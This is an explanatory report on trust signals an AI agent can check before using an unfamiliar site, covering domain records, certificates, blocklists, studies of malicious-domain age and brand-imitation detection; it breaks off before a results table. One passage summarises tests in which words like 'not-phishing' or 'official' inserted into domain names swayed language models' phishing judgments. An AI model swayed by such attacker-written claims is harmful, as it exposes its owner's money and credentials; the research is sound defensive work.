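# Trust signals an AI agent can check before using an outside website or service

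## What an agent can look up about an unfamiliar service

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by opening links, filling in forms, logging in to accounts, making payments and calling tools that other people run. Some of these actions involve websites and services that neither the agent nor its owner has used before. Before doing anything irreversible, the agent can look up facts about such a site, such as when its domain name was registered or who issued its security certificate. A trust signal is a fact about a domain or service that software can look up and that changes how likely the service is to be safe to use. A fact that is equally common among fraudulent and honest sites doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

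Suppose a small firm's agent receives an emailed invoice for €1,840 in the name of the firm's paper supplier. The payment address is pay.example.com, which the agent has never used. The agent holds the firm's card details.

The payment raises three separate questions. The identity question is whether the paper supplier runs pay.example.com or somebody else runs it under the supplier's name. The honesty question is whether whoever runs it will take only the €1,840 and keep the card number private. The continuity question is whether the same party runs it as last time. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A swindler can trade under a real name, and a supplier can let a domain lapse, allowing a stranger to register an address that the firm once paid in good faith.

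### Finding the registered domain

The agent first has to find the registered domain, the part of the address that somebody registered, to know whose name it is checking. The holder of a domain can put anything in front of it without asking anyone. In pay.example.com, the registered domain is example.com. In pay.example.com.example.net, it is example.net, and the holder of example.net chose the familiar-looking beginning.

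Taking the last two parts of the name gives the registered domain for .com addresses, but not for all others. For a British company's address, it would often return co.uk, a suffix that many unrelated companies share. No algorithm can find the boundary, because each registry sets its own policy on the level at which people may register names. Mozilla volunteers therefore maintain the Public Suffix List, with submissions from registries. The list defines a public suffix as the part of a name that the individual registrant does not control. To get the registered domain, the agent finds the longest suffix on the list that matches the address and adds the next part to the left.

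The Public Suffix List usually changes a few times a week, and its maintainers warn against building a fixed copy into software. According to *Present and Future of the Public Suffix List* (2023), by the industry anti-abuse group M3AAWG, one or two volunteers maintain the list on a best-efforts basis, although browsers rely on it for security decisions. An agent's first step therefore depends on a source that comes with no guarantee.

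Domain lookups are less informative on shared platforms, where different users have different subdomains of one service. ICANN's guide *The Public Suffix List* (2020) cites Tumblr as an example. An attacker can open a page on such a platform under a name like usps-tracking-service.blogspot.com, which appears in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), a study of phishing domains. The attacker's subdomain has no registration record of its own, and if the agent reduces the address to blogspot.com, everything it then looks up describes the blogging platform rather than the person who wrote the page.

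### The registration record

A registry is the organisation that runs a top-level domain such as .com and keeps its master database. A registrar is a company that registers names in that domain for customers, who are called registrants. Registration data is the public record of when a registrant registered a domain and which registrar they used.

Software reads this record through one of two protocols. WHOIS dates from the 1970s and returns loosely formatted text. The Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), which appeared in 2015, returns structured data that a program can parse reliably. ICANN (2025) made RDAP the definitive source for generic top-level domains, such as .com and .org, from 28 January 2025. From that day, most registries and all registrars for those domains no longer had to run WHOIS. *The current state of RDAP* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific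 internet address registry, counts 374 generic top-level domains that no longer offered WHOIS by September 2025. An agent whose tools support only WHOIS will often get no answer.

To look up example.com in RDAP, the agent first checks a file kept by IANA, which manages the root of the domain name system, to find the server for .com. It then queries that server about the domain. Country-code domains such as .de or .eu are less uniform. According to APNIC, about 60% of them have an RDAP service, and they have no collective obligation to offer one. A failed lookup is weak evidence about a domain, because it may have no RDAP service or its server may be missing from IANA's file.

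What comes back for a generic domain depends on ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), which took effect in August 2025 and which ICANN last revised in May 2026. Its main rules are these:

| Field | In the public record | Who supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| Creation date, expiry date, registrar, status, abuse contact | Always | Registry or registrar |
| Date of last update | Where one exists | Registry or registrar |
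| Name servers | Where the domain has them | Registrant |
| Registrant's country | Yes | Registrant |
| Registrant's organisation | If the registrant agrees; otherwise the registrar may hide it | Registrant |
| Name, street, postal code, phone | Hidden where privacy law requires it, and often optional to hide elsewhere | Registrant |
| Email address | Where the registrar hides it, a forwarding address or web form instead | Registrant |

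A fraudster cannot enter a false creation date, because the registry generates it, but the registrant supplies the country and organisation. If the registrant uses a privacy service covered by the policy's rules, the record shows the service's details, including its country, instead of the customer's. The organisation is also often missing. INWX, a German registrar, hides the field by default, according to its notice *Important updates to the ICANN Registration Data Policy*.

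Anyone may ask a registrar to disclose the hidden fields. The request must identify the requester and state a legal basis. The registrar has two business days to acknowledge it and normally up to thirty more calendar days to answer, so an agent can't count on an answer before paying an invoice due the same day. A 24-hour track covers threats to life, critical infrastructure and children, but only for law enforcement and similar authorities, and only once ICANN has a working system to authenticate them.

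Suppose the record for example.com gives a creation date in 2014, a well-known registrar, a British registrant and no organisation. The date is evidence against the simplest fraud, in which somebody buys a name, uses it for a week and abandons it. It does not connect the domain with the paper supplier or show when the present owner acquired it. ICANN defines the creation date as the moment when the registry database first held the domain object, so the date stays the same when a buyer takes over an existing registration. For some domains the lookup returns no date.

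A domain's registration record can mislead an agent even when it is complete and accurate. Lim and colleagues distinguish maliciously registered domains, which attackers register to commit abuse, from compromised domains, which are legitimate domains whose websites attackers have taken over. Every registration field for a compromised domain describes the legitimate owner, so an agent that relies on the record could send a card number to an attacker.

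### The name system and the certificate

To get the numerical address it needs to connect, the agent sends the service's domain name to a resolver, a server that answers queries in the domain name system (DNS). The resolver obtains the answer from the domain's own name servers. The domain's holder controls that answer, and no one else vouches for it. If the domain uses DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures, a resolver can detect forged replies, but DNSSEC does not protect against a holder who deliberately points the name at a fraudulent server.

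An agent can also use the IP address to find out whose network the server is on. Chiao and Gibbs recommend combining registration age with the history of the address, the hosting provider's reputation and the character of neighbouring addresses. Their employer, Whois API, Inc., sells such data, which calls for some caution, but the advice is sensible as far as it goes. Large hosting companies rent to almost anybody, so an agent will most likely find an ordinary host whether the site is honest or not. Answers can also vary with where the query comes from. Lim and colleagues queried ten resolvers around the world because an attacker might direct a security company to one server and a victim to another. An agent running in a data centre may not see what its owner would see at the office.

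Next the agent opens an encrypted connection, and the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a public key (the openly shared half of a cryptographic key pair) to a domain name. A certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers accept, signs the certificate. It must first confirm that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to place a random value in the domain's DNS records.

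The certificate's other details depend on its type. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, agreed by certificate authorities and browser makers, a domain-validated certificate may include no details about its subject beyond the domain name and a country. An organisation-validated certificate must name an organisation, and the authority has to verify its existence and address through a government agency, a reliable third-party database, a site visit or a letter from somebody such as a lawyer or accountant. If pay.example.com presented an organisation-validated certificate in the paper supplier's name, that would be strong evidence that the site belongs to the supplier. Many honest small businesses have only domain-validated certificates, so the lack of an organisation-validated one is no reason for alarm.

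An agent can't tell from a domain-validated certificate whether a site is honest. Aas (2015) made this case in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* on behalf of Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority whose parent organisation he directed. He argued that authorities see little of a site's content, which can change much faster than anyone can issue or revoke certificates. An attacker refused by one authority can go to another, so the loosest authority's standards matter more than the strictest one's. Let's Encrypt nonetheless checked each domain against Google's list of dangerous sites from its launch until January 2019.

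Some direct evidence suggests that a certificate does little to separate good sites from bad. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared 762 Danish domains from a phishing blocklist with 1,260 popular Danish domains and 2,000 little-visited ones. It found a certificate for 88.1% of the popular domains, 42.6% of the little-visited ones and 35.4% of the phishing ones. Part of the gap may come from the search service that supplied the certificates, whose collection is incomplete, and the researchers could only presume that the little-visited domains were honest. But across many features, phishing sites differed visibly from popular sites and overlapped heavily with little-visited ones, and no single feature was reliable alone. A small paper supplier's site is little visited, so the comparison between phishing and little-visited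 sites is the relevant one for this invoice, even though the comparison with popular sites looks more encouraging.

A certificate issued since 15 March 2026 can last up to 200 days, and the certificate authority may rely on a check of domain control that was already up to 200 days old at the time of issue. That check can therefore be about 400 days old on the certificate's final day. In March 2029 the two limits fall to 47 and 10 days, which lowers the maximum age to 57 days. Until then, a domain may have a valid certificate even if it changed hands several months ago.

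### The certificate log and the blocklist

A site's current certificate describes only the present, but an agent can find earlier ones in searchable public logs. These logs are part of Certificate Transparency, a system that makes past entries hard to falsify. Each log computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every certificate, combines the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains, and signs it. If a log's operator removed or altered an old entry, the root would no longer match, and the system's monitors, which watch the logs, could prove it.

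Browsers push certificate authorities to use the logs. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Google Chrome rejects a publicly trusted certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from logs run by at least two different operators. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, began logging all its public web certificates on 1 June 2026 because Chrome's rules for authorities required it by the middle of that month. An agent that fetches pages through an ordinary programming library may have to check the timestamps itself. Chrome stops enforcing the rule after 70 days without an updated list of logs, so an agent using such an outdated copy loses this protection.

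In the invoice case, suppose the logs contain certificates for example.com going back to 2016 and a first certificate for pay.example.com from nine days ago. The older certificates suggest that somebody has operated a site there for years. The recent one could mean that the supplier has just set up online payment or that an intruder has just added a subdomain. The agent can't tell which from the logs, but it now has a specific question to ask. A very new certificate may not be in the logs yet, because a signed timestamp is only a promise to add it, normally within 24 hours. The logs may also never list "pay" if the holder uses a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under example.com.

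Last, the agent can check a blocklist, a list of addresses that a company or association has judged dangerous. The best known is Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome checks by default. A match is a strong reason to stop. No match means only that nobody has reported the site and confirmed it as dangerous so far, and lists differ in what they cover. The agent finds no match for pay.example.com.

Nothing the agent has collected connects the domain with the paper supplier, and further public lookups are unlikely to. Evidence of the link has to come from something the firm already holds, such as the address on earlier invoices, a contract, or a telephone number that did not arrive in the same email. People ordinarily check for invoice fraud the same way.

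### How an agent differs from a person at a browser

A bookkeeper who received the same invoice would probably skip these lookups. She would remember what the supplier's payment page looked like, or notice that her password manager had not offered to fill in the login. An agent that starts each task afresh has no such memory unless somebody builds one. The usual method is pinning, in which software records a service's address, key or interface when the owner approves it and checks it against that record at each later use. Pinning can confirm that a service is the same one as before only from the second visit on, because at the first payment there is no earlier record to check against.

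Chiao and Gibbs point out that an agent also works with its user's credentials and decides at runtime which services to trust, often without anyone knowing at the time. Security software that looks for malicious programs won't flag a bad decision, because the agent is a legitimate program. Speed makes this worse. A person who hesitates over a payment page has time to notice a problem, while an agent may pay within seconds.

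An agent is fast enough to run every one of these lookups on every payment, which no bookkeeper would do. Most of the roughly 100 billion RDAP queries made each month already come from automated systems, according to APNIC. Deciding what to do with the results is harder. A strict rule against young domains, for instance, would block some honest newcomers, since legitimate services also start out on newly registered names, as Chiao and Gibbs acknowledge.

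All of this concerns an agent judging a service. Much current work on agent identity instead aims to let a website recognise which agent is calling and for whom it acts. The two are easy to confuse because both use keys, signatures and registries. But a fraudulent payment page could correctly identify the firm's agent and its owner, and that would not make the agent any safer.

A supplier may itself be represented by an agent, for example one that negotiates the price and then issues the invoice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three bases for trust between agents. An organisation knows its own agents directly, partner organisations can rely on an agreement that binds them all, and strangers can only infer trust from behaviour, which is easy to manipulate. The paper also says the cryptographic standards for agent identity are ready, but there is no widely trusted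 public body to issue and verify these identities the way Let's Encrypt does for websites. For now, an agent that meets an unknown counterparty can find better public evidence about the counterparty's domain than about the counterparty.

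## How old malicious domains are when they are caught

The creation date is the easiest part of a registration record to turn into a rule, because a fraudster cannot falsify it and software can easily compare it with today's date. In *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, Liu, Li and Xu (2021) report that their employer, the network security company Palo Alto Networks, advises customers to block every domain for 32 days after registration. An agent could apply a similar rule and refuse to pay or log in at any domain less than 30 days old.

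How much harm such a rule would prevent depends on how old malicious domains are when people or agents visit them. Researchers can usually measure only the age at detection, which is the time from a domain's creation date to the day a security service first recorded or listed it.

### Two large measurements

In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) examined 1,520,050 registered domains from VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files and web addresses with many security scanners. VirusTotal had first seen each domain between January and May 2026, and at least five scanners had marked it as malicious. Mashood and Nabeel counted a domain as compromised if it ranked among the 500,000 most popular sites on the Tranco list or was at least three years old when VirusTotal first saw it. They classified 162,129 domains (10.7%) as compromised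 and treated the other 1,357,921 as maliciously registered.

Ages were available for 1,158,280 of the maliciously registered domains, and the median was 60 days. Of these domains, 7.4% appeared on VirusTotal within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week, and 90% were no more than 403 days old. The paper's abstract says that attackers used most of these domains within weeks of creating them, but "within weeks" is a loose description of a median of more than eight weeks.

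Lim and colleagues studied phishing only. Their 690,502 domains came from seven blocklists and covered July 2021 to October 2024, with most of them from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. They separated the two groups mainly by name and not by age. After removing the million most popular sites, they counted a domain as maliciously registered if it met any one of four conditions:

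- the address contained the name of a brand that phishers often target;
- the name was a misspelling or close variant of such a brand;
- the name contained no English word;
- somebody had registered it at the same time, and through the same registrar, as other domains with similar names.

Of the domains, 66.1% were classified as maliciously registered, and the rest were counted as compromised. The median age at detection was 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains and 86 days for compromised ones. The means were much higher, at 206.4 and 332.1 days, so each group had a long tail of old domains.

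Earlier data from the consulting group Interisle point to even quicker use. Of the domains reported for phishing in the year to April 2021, 57% were in use within 14 days of registration. The three sources' samples differ too much to show that attackers are waiting longer over time, although the delays appear to grow with each later source. Mashood and Nabeel's sample includes malware and every other kind of abuse that scanners look for.

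### What attracts attackers to a registrar

Attackers keep buying cheap new domains mainly because a domain loses most of its value to them once it is on a blocklist. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied where attackers get these domains. They narrowed 534,000 web addresses listed on three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024 to 14,474 domains that phishers had registered through 31 registrars. Nearly half of the domains cost $2 or less.

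They then ran a regression across 1,066 combinations of registrar and top-level domain to see which features were associated with more malicious registrations. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register domains automatically through an API had about five times as many malicious registrations as others. Free web hosting was associated with 88% more, and each dollar of advertised discount with 49% more. Restrictions on who may register were associated with 63% fewer, and checking the customer's email address or phone number before the sale with 70% fewer. The paper's abstract applies the 49% figure to any reduction in the fee, and Interisle has repeated it that way, but in the regression each dollar off the ordinary price was associated with only about 7% more.

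An agent can see the registrar's name in the record of every generic domain, but the name is a useful signal only if attackers and honest customers prefer different registrars. Nosyk and colleagues compared the malicious domains with about 15,400 benign ones from the same months and found that both groups mostly favored the same registrar features, such as automatic registration and free hosting. Only discounts and restrictions still separated the groups, and not by much. A $10 discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by about 14%, and restrictions lowered them by about 19%.

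A registrar's track record seems to be more informative than its features. Interisle (2026) checked the generic domains created in 2025 against eight blocklists. By the end of April 2026, the lists had included 87.6% of those sold by the registrar NICENIC and 4.7% of those sold by GoDaddy, the largest registrar. An agent could reasonably hesitate over a NICENIC domain, but it should not be much less careful with a GoDaddy one, because GoDaddy is so large that it sold almost four times as many of the listed domains as NICENIC did.

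### How the definitions remove old attackers

The age figures depend heavily on how each team defined a malicious domain. Mashood and Nabeel's rule counts a domain as compromised rather than malicious if an attacker registered it and waited three years to use it. They acknowledge that they may have missed strategically aged domains and call their result a conservative lower bound. Their age test moved 159,291 domains into the compromised group. If those domains are counted as malicious, about 12% of all the domains with a known age were over three years old, and the 90th percentile rises from 403 days to more than three years. Nobody can tell from the data how many of the 159,291 domains had honest owners.

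Nosyk and colleagues used a tighter limit. They kept a domain only if it reached a blocklist within 90 days of registration and the registrar or registry then suspended it within a month. These conditions cut 108,000 domains to 28,000. They make it unlikely that the sample includes hacked sites, which suited a study of registrars, but they also mean that *INFERMAL* has no evidence about older malicious domains. The suspension condition also excludes names that stayed up, so the sample overrepresents registrars and registries that act on abuse. In the .loan domain, according to Interisle, only 7.2% of 76,892 blocklisted names had left the domain name system before their first anniversary.

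Lim and colleagues did not use an age limit, but their compromised group has a median age of 86 days, which is very young for legitimate websites that somebody later hacked. Interisle treats any domain blocklisted within 90 days of registration as malicious, because such domains are usually too new for a hacker to have broken into. By that test, more than half of Lim and colleagues' compromised domains were malicious, and the malicious share would rise from 66.1% to over 80%, assuming that domains without dates resemble those with them. Lim and colleagues also made some errors in the other direction by treating a brand name in the subdomain as a sign of malicious registration. A hacked site on which the attacker had added a "usps-security" subdomain would count as maliciously registered.

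### Age at detection and age at attack

A domain may have been deceiving people for some time before anyone lists it. *MANTIS* (2025), a paper from Palo Alto Networks, presents a system that looks for new domains on servers attackers have used before. It identifies malicious domains days to weeks before they appear on popular blocklists, so the evidence was available earlier, though the attacks may not have begun by then. Some blocklists are also slower than others, and four of those that Lim and colleagues used typically added a domain two to four days after APWG did.

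Some malicious domains never appear on a blocklist, so they have no age at detection. In May 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 domains belonging to FUNNULL, a company that supplied web infrastructure to investment scams. Interisle found that only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists it follows. In three top-level domains, it also searched for unlisted domains related to the listed ones and found 38% to 63% more that the same people had probably registered. The age figures in this section therefore cover only the malicious domains that somebody noticed.

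Mashood and Nabeel measure a domain's age from its creation to the day VirusTotal first recorded it, which may be earlier than the day five scanners flagged it as malicious. An agent that checked VirusTotal on the day the domain was first recorded might have found no warning.

### What a 30-day rule would miss

None of the studies gives the share of domains under 30 days old, but their figures give a range for it. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, 29.9% of the maliciously registered domains were at most a week old and 50% were at most 60 days old, so between about 30% and 50% were under 30 days old. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table, which covers only domains with a known age.

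| Domains | Age at detection | Share a 30-day rule would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Maliciously registered, all kinds of abuse, 2026 | Median 60 days | 30–50% |
| The same, with the domains over three years old put back | Median over 60 days | 26–44% |
| Maliciously registered, phishing, 2021–2024 | Median 16.3 days | More than 50% |
| Counted as compromised, phishing, 2021–2024 | Median 86 days | Less than 50% |
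| All phishing domains, 2021–2024 | Median 42.4 days | Less than 50% |

The rule would do somewhat better in use than the table suggests, because an agent checks a domain's age when it visits, and the domain is often younger then than when it is detected. It is hard to say how much better. If the median domain in Mashood and Nabeel's study had started its attack three weeks before it appeared on VirusTotal, it would still have been 39 days old when the attack began.

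A phishing domain's age at detection also depends on whom the attacker imitates. Lim and colleagues found a median age of 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service, so a rule that blocks domains less than 30 days old would stop most of them. For domains imitating Microsoft, the median was 440.4 days. Part of the difference comes from hacking, since Lim and colleagues classed 47% of the Microsoft domains as compromised and only 10% of the postal ones. The rule would protect an agent that handles office logins much less than one that pays delivery charges.

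I estimate from these figures that a 30-day rule stops roughly a third to a half of the malicious domains that end up on blocklists. That is enough to justify a lookup that takes almost no effort. Other malicious domains get past the rule in three main ways, and an attacker can choose any of them.

### Compromised websites

An old creation date makes a compromised website look safer, even though the honest owner registered the domain long before the attacker took over the site.

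Most estimates put compromised sites at about a quarter of phishing domains. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, a report for the European Commission by Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), found about 25% in the second quarter of 2021. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted 77% of more than 1.5 million phishing domains as maliciously registered, which leaves 23%. *Phishing Landscape 2026*, by Strutt and Piscitello (2026), gives about three quarters maliciously registered in recent years. These teams use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Strutt and Piscitello also count a domain as compromised whenever they cannot show that it was malicious.

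Mashood and Nabeel's much lower figure of 10.7% may come from their sample, which included only domains that VirusTotal first recorded in 2026. A well-known site that VirusTotal had recorded years earlier would probably be left out, even if it was hacked in 2026.

The share also varies with the kind of domain. Bayer and colleagues found that hacked sites made up 42% of the abusive names under European country codes, while attackers using newer generic domains such as .top tended to register their own names. European country-code names were rarely abusive, at 0.8% of the total. An agent paying a European supplier on an old national domain is therefore unlikely to encounter abuse, but if it does, there is a substantial chance that the site was hacked.

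### Domains left dormant

An attacker can also register a domain and wait before using it. The registration fee covers the first year, so waiting 31 or 91 days costs nothing extra. Defenders who publish an age limit tell attackers how long to wait. This is signal inversion, in which an attacker deliberately passes a test that defenders rely on in order to look trustworthy.

A new legitimate service usually gains visitors gradually, so Liu and colleagues searched for domains that had been quiet for months or years and then quickly jumped into the most active 5% by traffic. In September 2021 they found about 26,000 a day. They classed 3.8% of these as malicious, compared with 1.27% of newly registered domains. By that measure, a sudden rise in traffic after a long quiet period is a worse sign than a recent registration. It is still a weak sign, since more than 96% of these domains were not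 known to be malicious, and a single VirusTotal scanner's verdict was enough to count a domain as malicious.

Some well-known examples of malicious domains left idle before use come from espionage. In 2018, the intruders who hid a trojan in SolarWinds network software registered the domain that would control it. They left the domain almost unused until March 2020, when its traffic rose about 165-fold. Two domains behind the Pegasus spyware dated from 2019 and became active in July 2021. An agent would have little reason to visit addresses like these, which exist to give instructions to malware, but it might encounter a phishing domain. One such domain, mailingmarketing.net, was created in 2020 and acquired 47 machine-generated subdomains in September 2021. Their long names began like a secure login address, and they led to a fake virus scan. An agent that checked only the domain's age would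 have found that it was about a year old.

The practice of leaving domains idle before using them has continued since 2021 and extends beyond a few patient groups. Interisle counted 2.32 million domains created in 2024 that blocklists added only between June and December 2025. All were at least five months old by then, so a rule against domains younger than 30 or 90 days would not have stopped any of them on the day of listing. Some may have been in use earlier without anyone noticing, but Interisle says that some criminals leave domains idle for months because reputation systems place less trust in young ones. In November and December 2025, customers of the Japanese registrar GMO registered more than a million .bond names, almost all of them meaningless strings, at about $0.75 each. Blocklists began adding these names faster in late March 2026, when the names were three to five months old.

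For aged domains, traffic is a better clue than registration date. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that includes Liu and colleagues, acknowledges that a detector restricted to new registrations cannot catch aged domains, and proposes examining a domain again when it starts to carry traffic. An agent can't see other people's traffic unless its owner buys that data, but certificate logs are a partial substitute. A ten-year-old domain whose first certificate dates from last week has probably just come into use, though the logs don't show why.

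### New pages on old platforms

A phisher can get past an age rule for free by opening an account on a hosting platform. The registered domain then belongs to a large company and may be a decade old, even if the page is an hour old. Bayer and colleagues found that phishers made heavy use of free hosting and subdomain services because they cost nothing. Strutt and Piscitello give three more reasons in another instalment of their series. Companies tend to trust every address under base domains such as pages.dev and windows.net, the platform supplies a valid certificate, and some platforms offer AI tools that can make a near-identical copy of a brand's page with a working login form.

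The large studies barely cover this route, because they count registered domains. Nosyk and colleagues excluded subdomain providers, and Lim and colleagues removed them along with other popular sites. Interisle counts a platform such as web.app once, however many phishing pages its users put there. The percentages in the table therefore leave out nearly all platform pages, and an age rule would stop almost none of them.

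Looking up the subdomain instead of the platform does not solve the problem, because a subdomain has no registration record. It may also be missing from the certificate logs, because shared and wildcard certificates are common on free hosting platforms (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, 2026, *Phishing in the Noise*). The most useful step is to recognise that the address is on a shared platform and disregard the platform's age. For example, a paper supplier that takes card payments on a free pages.dev address warrants a telephone call to check that it is legitimate, however old pages.dev is.

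### Missing dates

An age rule also can't be applied to a domain without a known date. Lim and colleagues found dates in registration records (WHOIS and RDAP) for 431,011 of their 690,502 phishing domains, or 62.4%. They raised the coverage to 76.3% by adding archived zone files (the registries' lists of active domains), certificate logs, and passive DNS (records of past lookups).

Mashood and Nabeel did better, but about 200,000 of their maliciously registered domains, or 15%, had no usable age because the creation date was missing or fell after the day VirusTotal first saw the domain. A creation date can fall after the first sighting when a domain lapses and somebody registers it again, which resets the date. Re-registration is common. Paganini (2026), in *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware*, reports an estimate by the security company Infoblox that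 nearly 20% of new registrations in the first half of 2026 were for domains that had a previous owner.

When Mashood and Nabeel had no date for a domain, they could sort it using only the popularity test, so a hacked site that was old but little known would have counted as maliciously registered.

An agent can use the date of a domain's first certificate or first recorded lookup as a substitute for its registration date, if it accounts for the likely error. Either event can come long after registration but normally not before it, so these dates tend to make a domain look younger than it is. As a result, the agent will judge some legitimate services unsafe but will rarely mistake a new domain for an old one.

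If an agent accepts domains when no source gives their registration date, the 30-day rule loses much of its value. With registration records alone, the rule would have stopped less than a third of Lim and colleagues' phishing domains at detection, assuming the undated ones were about as old as the rest. Attackers would also have a reason to register where dates are hard to get. If the agent refuses undated domains, it turns away honest businesses in every country whose registry publishes no dates. Bayer and colleagues recommended in 2022 that country-code registries offer full registration data through RDAP, as generic ones do, but many still have no RDAP service. Asking the agent's owner before paying is better than automatically accepting or refusing undated domains.

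## How well software detects imitation of a brand

Even when an agent finds no registration date for a domain, it can still examine the domain's name. A lookalike domain is one whose name imitates that of a known organisation. Suppose the paper supplier in the invoice example is called Harwick and its genuine domain is harwick.example. (The endings .example and .test exist only for illustrations and testing, so nobody can register the names below.) An attacker could imitate the name in five ways:

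| Kind of imitation | Invented example | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | harwcik.example | Swapped two letters |
| Substituted characters | harvvick.example | Wrote two v's in place of the w |
| Added words | harwick-billing.example | Joined a plausible word to the brand |
| Another ending | harwick.test | Registered the same name under a different ending |
| Brand in a subdomain or path | harwick.billing-desk.test | Put the brand in front of an unrelated registered domain |

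An agent that reduces the last address to its registered domain gets billing-desk.test, which doesn't contain the name Harwick. Software therefore has to search the whole address for brand names as well. A brand name in a subdomain does not prove fraud, since some payment companies give each customer a subdomain.

### Comparing two names

Software usually measures resemblance by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one name into another.

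To compare harwick with harwcik, a program can ignore the letters that the two names share at the start (harw) and at the end (k), since they don't affect the answer. That leaves "ic" and "ci". The program then fills in a grid, in which each cell gives the distance between the string at the left of its row and the string at the top of its column:

| | (nothing) | c | ci |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
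| **i** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **ic** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first row and the first column count letters, because turning nothing into "ci" takes two insertions. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, and the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the last letters of the two strings differ. For the bottom right cell, the last letters are c and i, and all three neighbouring cells contain 1, so the distance is 2. The two changes are deleting the i and inserting it after the c. Some programs count a swap of neighbouring letters as one change, which would give a distance of 1.

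The programmer has to decide how small an edit distance should raise an alarm, and no limit suits every name. Harwich, an English port, is one change from the brand name Harwick, while the attacker's misspelling, harvvick, is two changes away. A hurried reader would hardly see the difference between harvvick and Harwick, so a well-designed program first converts characters that look alike to a common form. Edit distance doesn't help with harwick-billing, which is eight changes away, so the program also has to search for the brand inside longer names.

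All of these comparisons need a second name, so the software must have a list of the brands to protect and their genuine domains. Without those domains, it would treat harwick.example itself as a perfect imitation, and it could not tell whether harwick.test belongs to the supplier or to somebody else.

Ordinary code detects brand imitation more dependably than a language model reading the address, because models often accept disguised addresses, as they did in the *MalURLBench* (2026) tests. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) measured how much it helps a model to have a list entry giving the brand and its genuine domain. They made up a lookalike name for each of 64 brands, mostly technology companies, by misspelling the brand and adding the words "developer" and "test". They asked five open-weight models whether each name deserved an alert. In one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B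 raised an alert on every imitation and on no genuine domain when the prompt included the list entry. Without it, the model still passed every genuine domain but missed 12% of the ordinary imitations and 45% of those with a denial such as "not-phishing" added to the name.

Including the genuine domain in the prompt did not protect every model. Denials in the name still cut the share of names that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged from 90% to 45%. Claims of approval had the opposite effect on Llama when the prompt named no brand. It flagged an average of 98% of names containing one of five words such as "official" and "verified", against 32% of names with an unrelated word of the same length. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, misjudged genuine domains at least 16% of the time in every setting. All five models are well behind the best current ones, but the weakness comes from letting the attacker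 write part of the evidence. A program that splits a name at its hyphens and compares each piece with the brand list ignores such claims.

### How much a name reveals

Most malicious domains do not contain a brand name. Mashood and Nabeel took 7,154 brand names from the 10,000 most popular sites and searched for them in the domains that they had classed as attacker-created. They found a brand name in 114,034 of these domains, or 8.4%. WhatsApp was the most common, appearing in 19,511 domains.

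The true share of imitations could be higher or lower. Mashood and Nabeel searched for exact brand names in the registered domain, without its ending, so they would have missed misspellings such as harwcik and brand names in subdomains or paths. But their list also included "logi", from Logitech's web address, which matched 5,900 domains. Most of these probably have nothing to do with Logitech, because "login" contains the same four letters. Without them the share would still be about 8%. The sample also covers malware and other abuse that need not imitate anyone. Even so, an agent that relied on finding a known brand in the domain would have missed more than nine in ten of the domains in the sample.

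A page's address reveals more about whether the page is phishing than about which brand it imitates. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) found that the two commercial models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, correctly identified the brand a phishing page imitated about 30% of the time from the address alone and about 94% of the time from a screenshot.

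Domain names that resemble a brand are often harmless. In CircleID's *Fake Domains, Real Damage*, Quinn Taggart of CSC, a company that sells brand protection, reports on domains that used lookalike characters to imitate the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Third parties owned 88% of these domains, but only 2% of the third-party domains led to malicious content. Another 40% showed advertising or a parking page, 39% were inactive, and 19% had a live site unconnected with the brand's owner. Among the domains with a working site of their own, about one in ten was therefore malicious. An agent will encounter a higher share of malicious domains because attackers send out links to them. Some inactive domains may also become dangerous later, and 32% of the third-party domains were inactive but had mail servers set up.

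### Comparing the page with the domain

The invoice's payment address, pay.example.com, resembles no brand, so comparing names doesn't help to judge it. Another kind of detector identifies the brand that the page presents itself as, looks up that brand's genuine domains in a list, and reports phishing if the page's domain is not among them. Some versions first check that the page asks for a password or other credentials. Phishers find the domain check hard to avoid, because a page must display the brand to deceive anyone and they can't host it on the brand's own domain. If the detector recognises no brand, it treats the page as harmless.

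Two detectors of this type, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, recognise logos from a handmade list of 277 brands. In *KnowPhish*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) automatically built a list of about 20,000 brands from Wikidata, a public database. It covers every organisation in the industries that phishers favour, such as banks and postal services, and the most popular companies in other industries. The list includes each brand's logos, alternative names and domains. Their detector also uses a language model to read the page's text, so it can recognise a brand that appears without a logo.

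Li and colleagues tested the detectors on 5,000 phishing pages from the second half of 2023 and 5,000 pages from the 50,000 most popular sites. Ji and Kim used 19,131 phishing pages reported to APWG between January and September 2024, and legitimate pages from 243 brands. The table shows the results. The false-alarm rates in its first three rows are calculated from the share of alarms that were correct.

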